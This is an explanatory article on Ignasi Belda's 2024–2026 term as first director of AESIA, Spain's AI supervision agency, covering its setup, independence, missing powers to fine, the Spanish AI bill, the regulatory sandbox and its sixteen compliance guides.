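# Ignasi Belda as first director of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency (2024–2026)

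## Who Ignasi Belda is and how the agency was set up

Ignasi Belda is a Spanish computer scientist and entrepreneur who was the first director general of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. He held the post from 12 June 2024 to 6 January 2026. His full name, Ignacio Belda Reig, appears in the notice of his appointment in Spain's state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (*Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024*, 2024). AESIA is based in A Coruña, in north-west Spain, and its main task is to apply the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

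### The law the agency was to apply

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, seven weeks after Belda's appointment. It bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated matters. Firms may sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, only if the systems meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. For another group of systems, the main duty is transparency. A company that runs a chatbot, for example, must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Other systems, such as spam filters, carry hardly any new duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, have their own rules and are supervised by the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

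EU legislators spread these duties over three years. The original timetable ran as follows.

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most rules on penalties; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring |
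| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

Each state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which can check AI systems on the market and order corrections, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Belda was in office for the first two dates and left seven months before the third. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

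### Career and selection

Belda trained as a computer engineer and has doctorates in applied AI and in the law of science and technology. He founded six international AI companies, according to IAPP's *Ignasi Belda*, a speaker's biography from an association of privacy professionals. Much of his work was in biomedicine. In 2019 he founded MiWEndo Solutions, which developed a device meant to improve the detection of malignant polyps in colorectal cancer. He also ran the Barcelona Science Park, a public company with 110 employees and revenue of €18 million, for two years. According to UIC's *Dr Ignasi Belda, new director of the Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency*, when the AESIA post came up he was teaching on biomedical and bioengineering degrees at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya and coordinating the business specialisation there.

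This background suited someone who had to build an organisation from almost nothing. The Science Park had at least twice as many staff as AESIA reached in his time, and as the founder of a medical-device company he will have dealt with product regulation from the firm's side. But neither the IAPP's biography nor the government's profile of him lists a previous post in a ministry or a regulator, and his new job meant dealing with both every week.

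The competition opened on 8 April 2024 and drew 106 applications. An advisory committee of experts assessed a selection of the candidates on their technical record in AI, management skills, legal knowledge, ethical outlook, and contacts in business, universities and public institutions. Mayte Ledo, who was then secretary of state for digitalisation and AI and therefore the agency's president, proposed Belda to its Governing Council (Consejo Rector), which approved him on 12 June. This account comes from the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024), which names neither the experts nor the other candidates, so readers cannot tell from it how closely Ledo followed the committee's advice.

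### From decree to launch

The agency had existed on paper for more than nine months when Belda took over. Spain's budget law for 2022 authorised the government to promote its creation, and a law on start-ups took up the mandate at the end of 2022. The government then approved the agency's statute in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). The EU's AI Act, still a proposal at that point, would oblige every member state to choose a national supervisory authority. The government wanted one ready in advance, so it put the decree through an urgent procedure. Until the EU rules applied, the agency was to supervise by voluntary means such as quality seals.

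The Governing Council had to hold its first meeting within three months of the decree taking effect, and appoint the director at that meeting. The decree took effect on 3 September 2023, so the deadline was in early December. Belda was appointed six months after the deadline.

Things then moved faster. A week after his appointment he was in Brussels for a meeting of the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises on applying the Act. That same week the minister for digital transformation, José Luis Escrivá, presented the agency in A Coruña, and La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024), the government's report of the event, lists five missions for it:

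- to work as a think tank and stimulate public debate on AI
- to carry out the supervisory tasks of the AI Act
- to coordinate with the AI Office and the other national authorities
- to promote innovation, partly through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing AI systems
- to take part in international discussions of AI rules

AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the agency's initial plan as revised in August 2024, added to the list an AI safety institute and a national centre that would certify high-risk systems. The certifier and the supervisor would then belong to the same agency. Under the plan, the centre would have "functional independence", but its head would choose its members from AESIA's staff.

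### Planned staff and real staff

For these tasks, the plan provided for 23 staff in the first year and 41 from 2024 onwards, unless the agency's powers grew. The 41 posts would cost just over €2.5 million a year, and running costs and investment slightly under €2.5 million. The total was exactly €5 million, the amount the 2023 state budget had set aside for AI supervision, so the planners seem to have worked back from the money available.

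Of the 41 posts, fifteen belonged to the two subdirectorates that were to do the technical work, seventeen to the general secretariat and its divisions (personnel, budget, legal affairs and general services), and nine to the director and his support unit. In the smaller first-year version, the unit for investigating and supervising AI systems consisted of its head, one technical specialist and a secretary. The document's figures are better read as a first estimate than as the budget Belda actually had, because the August 2024 revision still gave spending for 2023 as a forecast.

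The agency began recruiting with its senior posts. On 28 August 2024 it opened a call to fill them by free appointment, a procedure in which a public body chooses at its discretion among qualified civil servants. By 10 October it had resolved only part of the call, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2024). In a reply to parliament before the first bans took effect, the government said it expected the agency to have 80 employees by 2025 and that the management team was already in place, according to La Voz de Ibiza's *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025*.

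In December 2025, with Belda about to leave, the ministry expected the agency's staff to reach 55 in the following quarter, so he left it with fewer than 55 people. That is up to a third more than the 41 posts in the initial plan, but at least 25 short of the government's figure of 80. The comparison with 80 deserves more weight because the government gave that figure after the AI Act had come into force, when it knew what the agency would have to do.

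### A Coruña and La Terraza

The agency's location is one likely cause of the slow growth. In March 2022 the government set up a procedure for spreading the headquarters of state bodies around the country, and AESIA was an early case. Cities applied, and on 5 December 2022 the Council of Ministers chose A Coruña. One criterion was the offer of a suitable, equipped building, and the city offered La Terraza, in the Méndez Núñez gardens. The Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Alberto Gago, Belda's successor, thanked the university for its support, which he called fundamental to the agency being based in the city.

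Under the statute, the city was to hand over the building, La Terraza, when the government approved the decree in August 2023. The ministry and the city council did not sign the agreement until 18 June 2024, according to a notice from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024). The government then expected to finish fitting out the building that summer, but its later reply to parliament described the remodelling as still to come. The public broadcaster RTVE was also still using the building, where it had worked for forty years. Its new premises in the city's post office building will not be ready until January 2028, according to Panorama Audiovisual (2025), so AESIA will presumably not have all of La Terraza before then. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) places the agency's seat in La Terraza in September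 2026, but that does not show whether the refurbishment is complete.

AESIA found it harder to recruit staff than to obtain a building. The initial plan assumed that a large share of the first 23 staff would be officials working elsewhere who would have to move to A Coruña. It therefore made a package of incentives one of the agency's first tasks and included about €280,000 for relocation in the 2024 estimate. If an official declined to move, the agency was to fill the post as fast as possible so that its work did not suffer. Officials who did move kept the seniority, grade and pay they had already earned, which protected them from loss but gave them little reason to move. The number who refused is unknown, so it is only an inference that the location contributed to the staff shortage, though AESIA had clearly anticipated the problem.

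### An agency under a secretary of state

AESIA is legally a state agency attached to a ministry. Spanish law also provides for independent administrative authorities, such as the data protection agency (AEPD) and the Nuclear Safety Council, whose legal form is meant to keep technical tasks outside the government's control. In his chapter of Alenza García, Alonso García and colleagues' collective volume *El derecho administrativo en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (January 2025), Agustín Gil Franco argued that AESIA needed to be an independent authority.

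Gil Franco first cites the budget law for 2022, in which parliament envisaged an agency with full organic and functional independence from the public administrations. He also cites the draft AI Act, which called on states to organise their authorities in a way that preserved their objectivity and impartiality. He adds that AI systems can affect privacy, free expression and the protection of personal data, and concludes that decisions about them should rest on technical grounds alone, without political intervention by the executive and with oversight by parliament.

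Under the statute that the government approved in 2023, however, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI presides over the agency by virtue of office. The president calls the council's meetings, breaks tied votes and may issue directives on how the agency carries out its functions. The president also proposes the director, whom the council appoints and can dismiss. The council originally had nine members, a majority of whom were the president and four officials of the same ministry. The plan of August 2024 describes a council of fourteen, with added seats for other ministries such as health, transport and the interior. This reduces one ministry's weight but not the government's overall control. Until the agency had its own budget, the ministry also paid its bills.

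AESIA's ties to the government matter mainly because it would oversee public administrations as well as private firms. Under the plan, its inspectors would examine, on their own initiative, the AI systems that administrations use, and issue binding reports on whether those systems may continue. If they found a ministry's system for sorting benefit claims unlawful, the order to stop would come from a body whose president is a political appointee of the same government and whose council consists mostly of ministry officials.

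The plan responds that the agency exercises its powers "with full autonomy". It defines autonomy as the capacity to manage the resources the agency receives, and bases independence on the training, specialisation, professionalism and individual responsibility of its staff. The statute defines independence the same way but uses the narrower term "technical independence". This argument has some merit, since a career civil servant with a secure post can sign an unwelcome report at less risk than a political appointee could. The plan also defends the state-agency form as quicker and more flexible to run. But it does not address the objection, which concerns the people who choose, fund and can remove the agency's director, rather than the staff who write its reports. Whether the arrangement breaks EU law is a separate question. Article 70 of the final AI Act requires national authorities to use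 their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but does not prescribe who may preside over them.

### Departure and succession

Belda served less than a third of the director's five-year term. On 18 December 2025 the Governing Council members present voted unanimously to approve his departure, effective 6 January 2026. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) states that he left at his own request and that the council thanked him for his services. Neither this notice nor the ministry's press release gives any further reason.

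A second *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) in the Boletín Oficial del Estado records that the council appointed Alberto Gago at the same meeting, with effect from 7 January. Unlike Belda when he started, Gago already knew the law and the administration from the inside. He had studied translation, European law, data protection and international relations, and worked for eight years at the European Commission, partly on EU data law. He then advised the secretary of state for four years, took part in the negotiations on the AI Act during Spain's presidency of the EU Council, and helped to design both the Spanish sandbox and AESIA. Just before joining the agency, he headed an office in the secretariat of state. His appointment could concern anyone worried about the agency's independence, because the president had proposed a director from her own department.

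The fullest official account of Belda's record is the announcement of his replacement, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), which AESIA (2025) also published on its website. The ministry credits Belda with launching the agency and setting it up in A Coruña, with a very active part in some twenty EU working groups, and with a channel for citizens' questions about AI that had received more than 500 enquiries. It says AESIA "collaborated" on the sandbox, a project that the secretary of state's department promoted. The ministry has an interest in praising this record because it also presided over the agency. Its announcement reports activity (staff, meetings and enquiries) but no inspections or fines.

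## Inspections, fines and the division of work with Brussels

Belda announced inspections and fines early in his tenure. In October 2024 he said AESIA would have an inspectorate, modelled on Spain's tax and labour inspectorates, that would start work in the first quarter of 2025. Its inspectors would open cases in response to complaints or on the agency's own initiative. He wanted fines to deter companies from breaking the law, not to raise revenue.

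The comparison with Spain's labour and tax inspectorates set a high standard for AESIA. Labour inspectors can enter a workplace without notice, and courts accept the facts they record unless the employer proves otherwise. Tax inspectors can demand a company's books. Both services have detailed statutory powers and large permanent staffs, whereas AESIA's investigation unit was to start with three posts.

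MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026) is an interview in an insurer's magazine that appeared two weeks after Belda had left the post. In it, he said that AESIA monitored the market with random checks that "help us gauge overall compliance with the law". It also responded to complaints that came through its consultation mailbox, the European alert system or other public bodies. He did not say how many checks the agency had made, on which products, or with what result. Such checks show how common a problem is without necessarily leading to action against a company.

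Of these channels, only the mailbox has a published figure. AESIA (2025) says it received 500 or more enquiries about the proper use of AI, which suggests that most were requests for advice. When Belda left, the agency had a channel that could receive complaints and, by his account, was doing some checking of products. There is no sign of a separate inspectorate or a penalty case.

### How high the fines can go

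Article 99 of the AI Act sets ceilings for fines. The best-known, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, applies only to prohibited practices. The ceiling for selling a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements is less than half as high. For most companies the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, but for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, it is the lower.

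| Breach | Ceiling in the AI Act | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small firm, turnover €4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Giving the authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |

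*El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), a press release on the Spanish AI bill from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, describes one prohibited practice as a chatbot that identifies users with a gambling addiction and uses subliminal techniques to draw them to a betting site. If the large company in the table ran this chatbot, its maximum fine would be €140 million, because 7% of its turnover is more than €35 million. For the small firm, the lower amount applies, so the maximum would be €280,000, or 7% of its turnover. If the higher amount applied instead, the maximum would be €35 million, almost nine times the firm's annual turnover.

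Member states decide how to grade fines below these ceilings. The first version of the Spanish bill, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's 2025 *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, added minimum fines. The large company would have paid between 2% and 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice, or €40 million to €140 million. The range for selling a high-risk system that did not meet the requirements was 1% to 2%, under the EU ceiling of 3%. The draft reserved the 3% maximum for more serious conduct, such as failing to report a serious incident or ignoring an order to correct a system.

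Several provisions fit Belda's view of fines as a deterrent. Unless the breach was very serious, a small firm could end a case by correcting the fault and compensating anyone it had harmed. When a company belonged to a group, the group's turnover counted, so a large business could not use a small subsidiary to limit its fine. Public bodies, however, would not have been fined. They would have received a warning and an order to correct the fault, and possibly faced disciplinary proceedings, so the deterrent for them would have been mostly reputational.

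### Why AESIA could not impose them

The AI Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, so a Spanish company that ran a social-scoring system after that date was breaking the law even though Spain had passed no law of its own. The Act's rules on penalties and national authorities did not yet apply. The government nevertheless told parliament that AESIA would begin inspections on 2 February and have full powers to fine from 2 August, according to La Voz de Ibiza.

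The rules on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, but they require each member state to set its own penalties and procedure within the EU ceilings. In Spain, Law 40/2015 on the public sector allows an authority to impose penalties only if a statute defines the infringements, the penalties and the procedure, as the ministry's 2026 press release acknowledges. AESIA's founding decree could not serve as that statute, because the government had approved it without a vote in parliament. If the agency had fined a company in the autumn of 2025, a court would very probably have annulled the fine.

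According to the ministry's later account, AESIA did not get the full power to fine that the government had promised for August 2025. Some press coverage still assumes it did, including El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). The ministry's account deserves more weight because it cites the legal rule, and the ministry had no incentive to point out that a power it had announced was missing.

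The legal basis for inspections was also uncertain. The 2025 draft presents the penalty rules as a legal basis for supervision and inspection as well as for fines. It would have given inspecting officials the status of public authority, which under Spanish law gives their findings more weight as evidence. They could have required laboratory tests, at the company's expense if it was later penalised, and had a dangerous system disconnected while the case was open. Anyone could have prompted a case by sending AESIA an anonymous tip. Without such powers, the agency could examine products on sale, ask questions and give advice, but a company that declined to answer probably risked little.

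Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, was in a stronger position. On 15 July 2025 it announced that it could already act against prohibited AI systems that processed personal data. MLex's *Spain's data protection authority ready to enforce AI Act's bans* (2025) describes this as a power to enforce the Act's bans. The CADE Project's *Spanish Data Protection Agency clarifies its role in enforcing EU's AI act* explains more precisely that Spain had not yet designated the AEPD under the AI Act, so it was relying on its existing data protection powers. Those powers come with a complete penalty regime, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

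If an employer used cameras to read its workers' emotions, which the AI Act bans in most cases, the system would process data about identifiable people, so the AEPD could investigate and fine the employer for breaching data protection law. The ministry gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. If the toy processed no personal data, the AEPD would have no grounds to act, and AESIA, which was meant to deal with such products, had no penalty to apply.

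### The Spanish AI bill

The government approved the draft on first reading in March 2025 and put it through an urgent procedure, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025). Belda explained its main points to law students at the Autonomous University of Barcelona that May. The final bill did not go to parliament until 26 May 2026, almost five months after he left. By then it had become a bill for an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house.

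The bill would divide supervision among authorities that mostly exist already. The division below comes from the explanatory part of the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) and from the government's slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026).

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Systems that no other authority covers, including most of those used in employment and education |
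| AEPD | Border management; biometric identification and categorisation |
| General Council of the Judiciary | AI in the justice system |
| Bank of Spain and CNMV, the securities regulator | AI in the financial sector |
| Directorate-general for insurance and pension funds | AI in the insurance market |
| Existing product-safety authorities | AI in products such as machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices |

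A single bank could therefore have three supervisors. AESIA would check the software that ranks the bank's job applicants, the Bank of Spain would check the software that scores borrowers, and the AEPD would check facial recognition in the bank's branches. In the slides, AESIA is the "arbiter" of this arrangement. It would be Spain's single point of contact on supervision. It could also temporarily take over from a product-safety authority that reported that it lacked resources, although AESIA was also short of staff.

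The government argues for dividing the work by expertise, since a medical-devices regulator already knows medical devices. There is also a legal reason for policing, borders and justice, where the AI Act requires supervisors with a particular guarantee of independence. AESIA would have had difficulty meeting that condition because it is an agency under a secretary of state. The first draft, in 2025, had AESIA supervising most high-risk biometric systems outside policing and border control, but the 2026 bill assigns biometric identification and categorisation to the AEPD because of its specialist knowledge.

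Congress referred the bill to its economy committee on 8 June 2026 and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. That month ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the text worried the country's top data protection authority. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a dossier from August, records the referral to committee. Parliament was then dissolved for an election on 29 November. According to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen con el fin* (2026), 89 government bills were pending at that point, and all lapse unless reintroduced. The AI bill was almost certainly among them, because an organic law in committee in the summer would still have needed a vote of the full Congress and passage through the Senate.

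As of late 2026, Spain still appears to lack the statute that AESIA needs to fine anyone, and the agency has imposed no known penalties. In May 2026, on Spain's initiative and with French support, the EU agreed to add AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes to its list of bans. The new ban began to apply on 2 December. AESIA cannot yet punish breaches of it, though the AEPD may be able to act when the images show real people.

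### Ready on schedule?

In June 2025, several European governments were calling for parts of the AI Act to be postponed, in what became known as the "stop the clock" debate. Belda took the other side, telling the regulatory news service MLex that AESIA would be ready to enforce the law on schedule (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Spain will be ready to enforce EU AI Act without delays*). The next deadline was just over six weeks away, and when it came Spain had neither passed its penalty rules nor formally designated its authorities. Belda may have meant only that his staff were prepared, and he did not control the bill. But a company that read his statement as a warning of fines from August would have been misled.

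The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus. Those for systems in fields such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The main argument for postponement was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to have, for instance, an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into tests that an engineer could run. Without the standards, each company would have had to guess what was sufficient, and a wrong guess or consultants' fees would have hurt small firms most. Many states had also not named their authorities in time, so enforcement would have varied between countries.

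The delay, however, means that the people the rules were meant to protect have to wait. De la Serna (2026) pointed out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the transparency duties started in August 2026, but protection against AI tools used in employment and migration did not. An applicant rejected by faulty software in 2026 cannot invoke the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready on time and gives others reason to hope for a second postponement.

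Spain's position slightly strengthens the practical case for delay, because AESIA could not have fined companies for ignoring the duties if they had started on time. But a legal duty has some effect even without fines, since customers can write it into contracts and injured people can cite it in court. The postponement removed those effects. It also gave Spain until December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin, to pass its law.

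### What Brussels supervises

The AI Office, rather than AESIA, supervises general-purpose models. In his interview with MAPFRE Global Risks, Belda therefore named Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini as exceptions to the agency's work. A few companies sell the same models in all 27 member states, so separate national investigations would repeat the same technical work. The Spanish bill accordingly leaves out infringements that EU law reserves to the Commission, whereas the 2025 draft had listed providers of general-purpose models among the companies it covered.

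The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and AESIA supervises the products that other companies build on them. If a Spanish firm uses an American model to make software that ranks job applicants, AESIA is responsible for the software and the AI Office for the model. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise the product as well. That puts much of what the public thinks of as AI outside AESIA's remit. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so neither it nor AESIA could have fined one under the AI Act at any point in Belda's tenure.

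For everything else, 27 sets of national authorities apply the same text, and they can interpret it differently. If one country treated a diagnostic tool as high-risk and another did not, the manufacturer would face two sets of duties for one product. EU working groups try to settle such questions in advance. Belda was to represent Spain in the group on health technology, which suited his background as the founder of a medical-device company. The ministry counted about twenty groups with Spanish participation, which shows how much of the agency's effort went into this work, but not which interpretations Spain proposed or whether other states accepted them.

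The AI Board is above these groups and has one seat for each member state. Belda attended its June 2024 meeting, but this does not establish that he held Spain's seat. The 2025 draft named no representative and left the choice to the secretary of state's department. It remains unclear who holds the seat.

AESIA's European work has continued under Gago. In September 2026 the agency hosted Polish and Lithuanian officials in A Coruña to advise them on the AI Act, Código Cero reported. The visit was part of an EU project to improve the Act's implementation in Spain, Poland and Lithuania.

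## The sandbox and the sixteen compliance guides

While AESIA lacked the power to fine, the Spanish government was already helping companies prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly through a regulatory sandbox. The developers of twelve AI systems worked through the Act's requirements there with advice from officials and outside experts. In October 2024 Belda predicted that the sandbox would be running before the end of the year, but it started in April 2025.

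The project was already behind when Belda spoke. The government had opened pre-registration for interested companies in October 2023 (eSmartCity, 2023), and BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) set the rules a month later, but the first call for applications did not come until 20 December 2024. The decree allowed up to sixty working days between a call and the decision on whom to admit, so a sandbox due to run by December would normally have needed a call by early October, about when Belda made his forecast. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, the minister had promised in October 2024 only to publish the call by the end of the year. He met that deadline, but the sandbox still had no participants when the year ended.

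### From application to exit

Companies and public bodies could apply with an AI system they had developed if they were resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there or belonged to a group led by a member based there. An organisation that only used a system could join together with the system's developer. The system had to be mature enough to go on sale by the end of the sandbox. The decree excluded military systems and several uses that the AI Act was about to ban, such as social scoring.

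Officials in the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI, whose head presides over AESIA, judged the applications on how innovative each system was, what effect it could have on society or business, how well its developer could explain the algorithm, and how good the technical report was. Small firms and start-ups received extra credit, and the officials sought a spread of high-risk uses. They had 44 applications by the closing date of 30 January 2025 and provisionally chose twelve on 3 April. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) describes each of the twelve.

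| Sector | Systems admitted |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); transcription of emergency calls in Galicia (a Galician research centre) |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
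| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of vehicles and crowds at transport sites (Imotion Analytics); cybersecurity for remote electricity metering (Loradix) |
| Machinery | Assistant that answers questions about operating instructions, built on Google's Gemini (Airbus) |
| Medical devices | Treatment of sleep problems at home (Bit&Brain); automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) |
| In vitro diagnostics | Estimates of the risk of diabetes and other metabolic diseases (Made of Genes) |

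None of the twelve came from education, migration or the courts, which the AI Act also treats as high-risk, so officials could learn less about those fields from the sandbox.

Each participant began by agreeing an implementation plan with the Secretariat of State. It then had to bring its system into line with the main requirements for high-risk AI, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping automatic logs and ensuring that a person could supervise the system. After a self-assessment, the participant filed its documents and, if officials found them satisfactory, presented the results to them in person. If the documents fell short, it had three months to correct them or it had to leave the sandbox. It also had to set up a way to monitor the system once customers were using it.

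Participants received no payment and no exemption from existing law, and they remained liable for damage they caused through negligence or by breaking the rules. They got training, draft guides and access to a panel of experts, who were also unpaid. Those who finished were to receive a document certifying their participation and a report evaluating their results.

Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme and received diplomas in June 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministry did not name the twelfth or explain why it was missing. Under the decree, a participant could withdraw for good reason, and officials could remove one for a serious incident or for failing to do the work.

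### Who ran the sandbox

The decree made the Secretariat of State the competent body for the sandbox and required it to run the project entirely from its own resources. When the department explained the call to companies in January 2025, the presenters listed in the programme included Alberto Gago, then a department official, but nobody from AESIA. AESIA describes itself as one of several supervisory authorities that supported the project. The others included the AEPD, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency.

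The decree reserved supervision of the sandbox to the Secretariat of State, but Belda counted supervising it among AESIA's main lines of work in an interview with MAPFRE Global Risks. His description fits what AESIA was meant to do later, since the agency's initial plan gives it the task of creating sandboxes.

At the closing event, AESIA presented plans for new calls under the Spanish AI bill, which would have let each market surveillance authority open sandboxes in its own sector. That bill has almost certainly lapsed, and the only other legal basis was the 2023 decree, whose maximum term of 36 months ended in November 2026. A second Spanish sandbox will therefore probably have to wait for new national rules.

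### A certification valid across Europe?

Belda said that firms that passed the sandbox's controls would hold a certification valid across Europe. Article 57 of the AI Act, which governs sandboxes, provides for something weaker, documents that a company can use to help show that its system complies. If the company asks, the authority must give it written proof of the activities it has successfully carried out. The authority also writes an exit report on the results and the lessons learned. Supervisors and certifiers must count both documents in the company's favour, so that the assessment goes faster where that is reasonable, but they can still conclude that the system doesn't comply.

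A conformity certificate comes from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to examine high-risk systems. The certificate is valid throughout the EU for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. Many high-risk systems do not need one. A company that sells software for hiring or credit scoring checks the system itself, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the label that lets a product circulate in the EU. Adevinta therefore needed no AI Act certificate for its ranking of job applicants, inside the sandbox or outside it. A facial recognition company such as Herta Security would need a notified body unless it followed European standards in full, and those standards were late.

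The Spanish sandbox offered even less than Article 57. Under the decree, a participant's self-assessment has no effect outside the sandbox and does not count as the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. The decree also used a November 2022 draft of the Act as its reference, although officials were to update the technical documents as negotiations went on. Article 57 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the sandbox closed, so it is doubtful whether authorities elsewhere have to give the Spanish papers any weight.

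The work itself could still save a company time. Made of Genes, for example, could show a notified body in another country the risk analysis and technical documentation it had prepared in Spain. The notified body would have less to ask for, but it would still have to examine the product. Belda's statement is true only in this loose sense, and a firm that took it literally might have put a system on the market without the assessment the law requires.

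The national certification centre that Belda also announced, and that AESIA's initial plan describes, might have issued real certificates. But it would first have had to become a notified body, which means passing an assessment by Spain's notifying authority and being reported to the Commission. The Act also forbids a notifying authority to do certifiers' work, so AESIA could not have both approved certifiers and been one. There is no sign that the centre has ever opened. Few companies urgently need it now that the high-risk duties have been postponed.

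### What the guides cover

The sandbox's most widely available product is a set of sixteen guides to the high-risk rules. The minister, Óscar López, announced them on 11 December 2025, less than four weeks before Belda left. AESIA hosts the guides on its website but credits the Secretariat of State with publishing them and lists itself among the authorities that collaborated.

Two of the guides introduce the AI Act, one of them through practical examples. Thirteen deal with particular duties, and the last is a manual for using checklists. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm that compiled the set in English, lists the subjects of the thirteen:

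- conformity assessment, quality management and risk management
- data governance, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- logs, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of incidents

The guides began as drafts that the Secretariat of State gave to the participating companies. The companies were to report anything unclear or unworkable as they applied the drafts, and officials and experts would revise the text. To keep trade secrets out of the published versions, the decree required officials to anonymise what they learned and to ask a firm's permission before using its methods as an example.

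The guides are not binding and do not replace the European standards still in preparation (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo*, 2025). Following them does not guarantee compliance with the Act, and a company can comply by other means. They are still likely to have some influence in Spain, because an AESIA inspector would find it awkward to penalise a firm for following a guide on the agency's own website.

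### Human oversight in a small firm

Belda reportedly presented the guides as plain texts that would spare firms the cost of consultants. The guide on human oversight is a good test of that claim because the duty sounds simple. It covers Article 14 of the Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use.

Suppose a firm of ten people sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the firm to make sure recruiters who use the software can understand its limits, so the firm has to test it and tell customers if, for instance, it ranks people with career breaks less reliably. Recruiters must also be able to interpret the result. A score out of 100 would probably not be enough on its own, but the screen could also show which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score.

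The firm must then address automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. It might hide the ranking until the recruiter has read a sample of the CVs. The recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking and to stop the system altogether. Finally, the firm must describe these measures in the instructions for customers and in the technical documentation for the authorities. The Act allows small firms to use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The firm can then use the checklist manual to assess how far it complies and plan how to close any gaps.

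A competent engineer could do much of this without a consultant. Judging how much oversight is sufficient is harder, and firms pay consultants largely for judgements of this kind. If recruiters are free to overrule the software but accept 98% of its rankings, a supervisor might decide that they are not exercising real oversight. Article 14 sets no threshold, and a non-binding guide cannot set a legally binding one.

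The sandbox gives some reason to doubt Belda's claim. Its participants had the draft guides and still received training, public consultancy and access to experts. The published versions should be better than those drafts, and a firm that has worked through the checklists will need fewer hours of paid advice. The guides are therefore more likely to reduce consultants' bills than to eliminate them.

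### Assessment and revision

No published study measures whether the guides help firms comply. On 23 October 2025, experts, participating companies and supervisory authorities met at the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública and discussed the guides' usefulness in groups of about fifteen. The ministry's website describes the event but gives no findings. The decree requires the Secretariat of State to publish a report with conclusions and recommendations from the sandbox, which would be the obvious place to assess whether the guides help.

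There is better evidence that people use the guides. HSF Kramer compiled the set in English, and *Todas las preguntas y respuestas sobre la IA y su nuevo Reglamento* (Álvarez Rodríguez, Eguíluz Castañeira and Rodríguez Gómez, 2026), a handbook for small firms and the self-employed, has a section on them as an aid to compliance. AESIA expects the Commission's working group to use them as a basis for the European guides. If it does, the Spanish guides will reach far more companies than the twelve in the sandbox.

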